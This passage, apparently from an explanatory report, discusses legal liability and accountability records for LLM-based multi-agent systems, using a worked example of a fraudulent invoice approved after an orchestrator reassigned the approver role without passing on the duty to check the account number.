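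A company that uses agents can also be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss two theories in US law. Negligent selection means choosing an agent without reasonable care, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control it. They think negligent supervision is the more likely claim when an AI agent chooses other agents. The finance manager's company could then be at fault for letting the orchestrator reassign approvals without limits, even though nobody at the company chose C for that invoice.

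It is less clear how much supervision is reasonable. Kolt (2026) warns that the usual remedies when one party acts for another (monitoring, incentives and enforcement) may not work for agents that make many decisions quickly and in ways people can't interpret. A court might therefore consider both the limits the company set beforehand and how many payments a person reviewed.

### Keeping permitted and current relationships apart

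In *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario propose a way to record who answers to whom as a team changes. They adapt a pattern that the software engineer Martin Fowler described in 1996 for human organizations.

One part of the system stores what is permitted, for example that an architect may supervise a developer. The other stores what is in force, for example that the agent architect-01 supervises frontend-angular-01. To create a relationship, the software:

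1. checks that the rules allow these two types of agent to have it,
2. checks that the attached duties have the right form, such as a minimum share of code that tests must cover,
3. creates the relationship with a start time and no end time, and
4. stores it and adds an entry to the audit log.

Each relationship includes the agent that delegates or oversees the work, the agent responsible for it, and the relationship's type, period, duties and status. The finance manager could then ask who was responsible for an invoice at 9:07, even if someone else is responsible now.

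Becattini and colleagues tested the design by adding a developer to a two-agent software team, which took 36 lines of configuration and no changes to the orchestration code. They estimate that the ordinary design would take more than 200 lines, about ten times the length of their sample code. They didn't measure running speed or test large teams, and they added an agent rather than moving a role mid-task.

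The invoice team needs to record a few more fields, because the relationship between two agents doesn't identify the invoice or the evidence that passed between them. Suppose A prepares invoice 417 with the false account number and B becomes its approver. At 9:06, before B has opened the supplier file, the orchestrator reassigns the approval to C. C approves the invoice at 9:07, and B, now free, pays it at 9:10. The real supplier complains a month later.

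| Field | Entry for the change at 9:06 |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 417, $4,800 |
| Role | Approver |
| Old and new holder | B, then C, with the model version of each |
| Who ordered the change, and why | The orchestrator, because B had 40 invoices waiting |
| Rule that allowed it | Reassignment rule, version 3 |
| Permissions | B's right to approve 417 ended at 9:06:01; C's began at 9:06:02 |
| Duties passed on | Check the amount |
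| Duties not passed on | Compare the account number with the supplier file |
| Material passed on | A's summary, without the original invoice |
| Actions still under way | None |
| Responsible person | The finance manager, who approved version 3 |

Someone relying on the 9:05 list of roles would blame B, while someone relying on the approval log would blame C. The role-change record shows that neither agent had the duty to compare account numbers when C approved the invoice. The manager should therefore change the reassignment rule so that all of a role's duties move with it, and halt any payment for which the "duties not passed on" field isn't empty.

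The record doesn't affect what the company owes the supplier, but it could help the company recover money from a vendor whose orchestrator dropped the duty. For that purpose, the company should store the record where the orchestrator can't access it, and keep it for as long as someone could bring a claim.

The manager also can't tell from the record whether C would have caught the false number if it had received the full set of duties. The manager would have to rerun the approval to find out.
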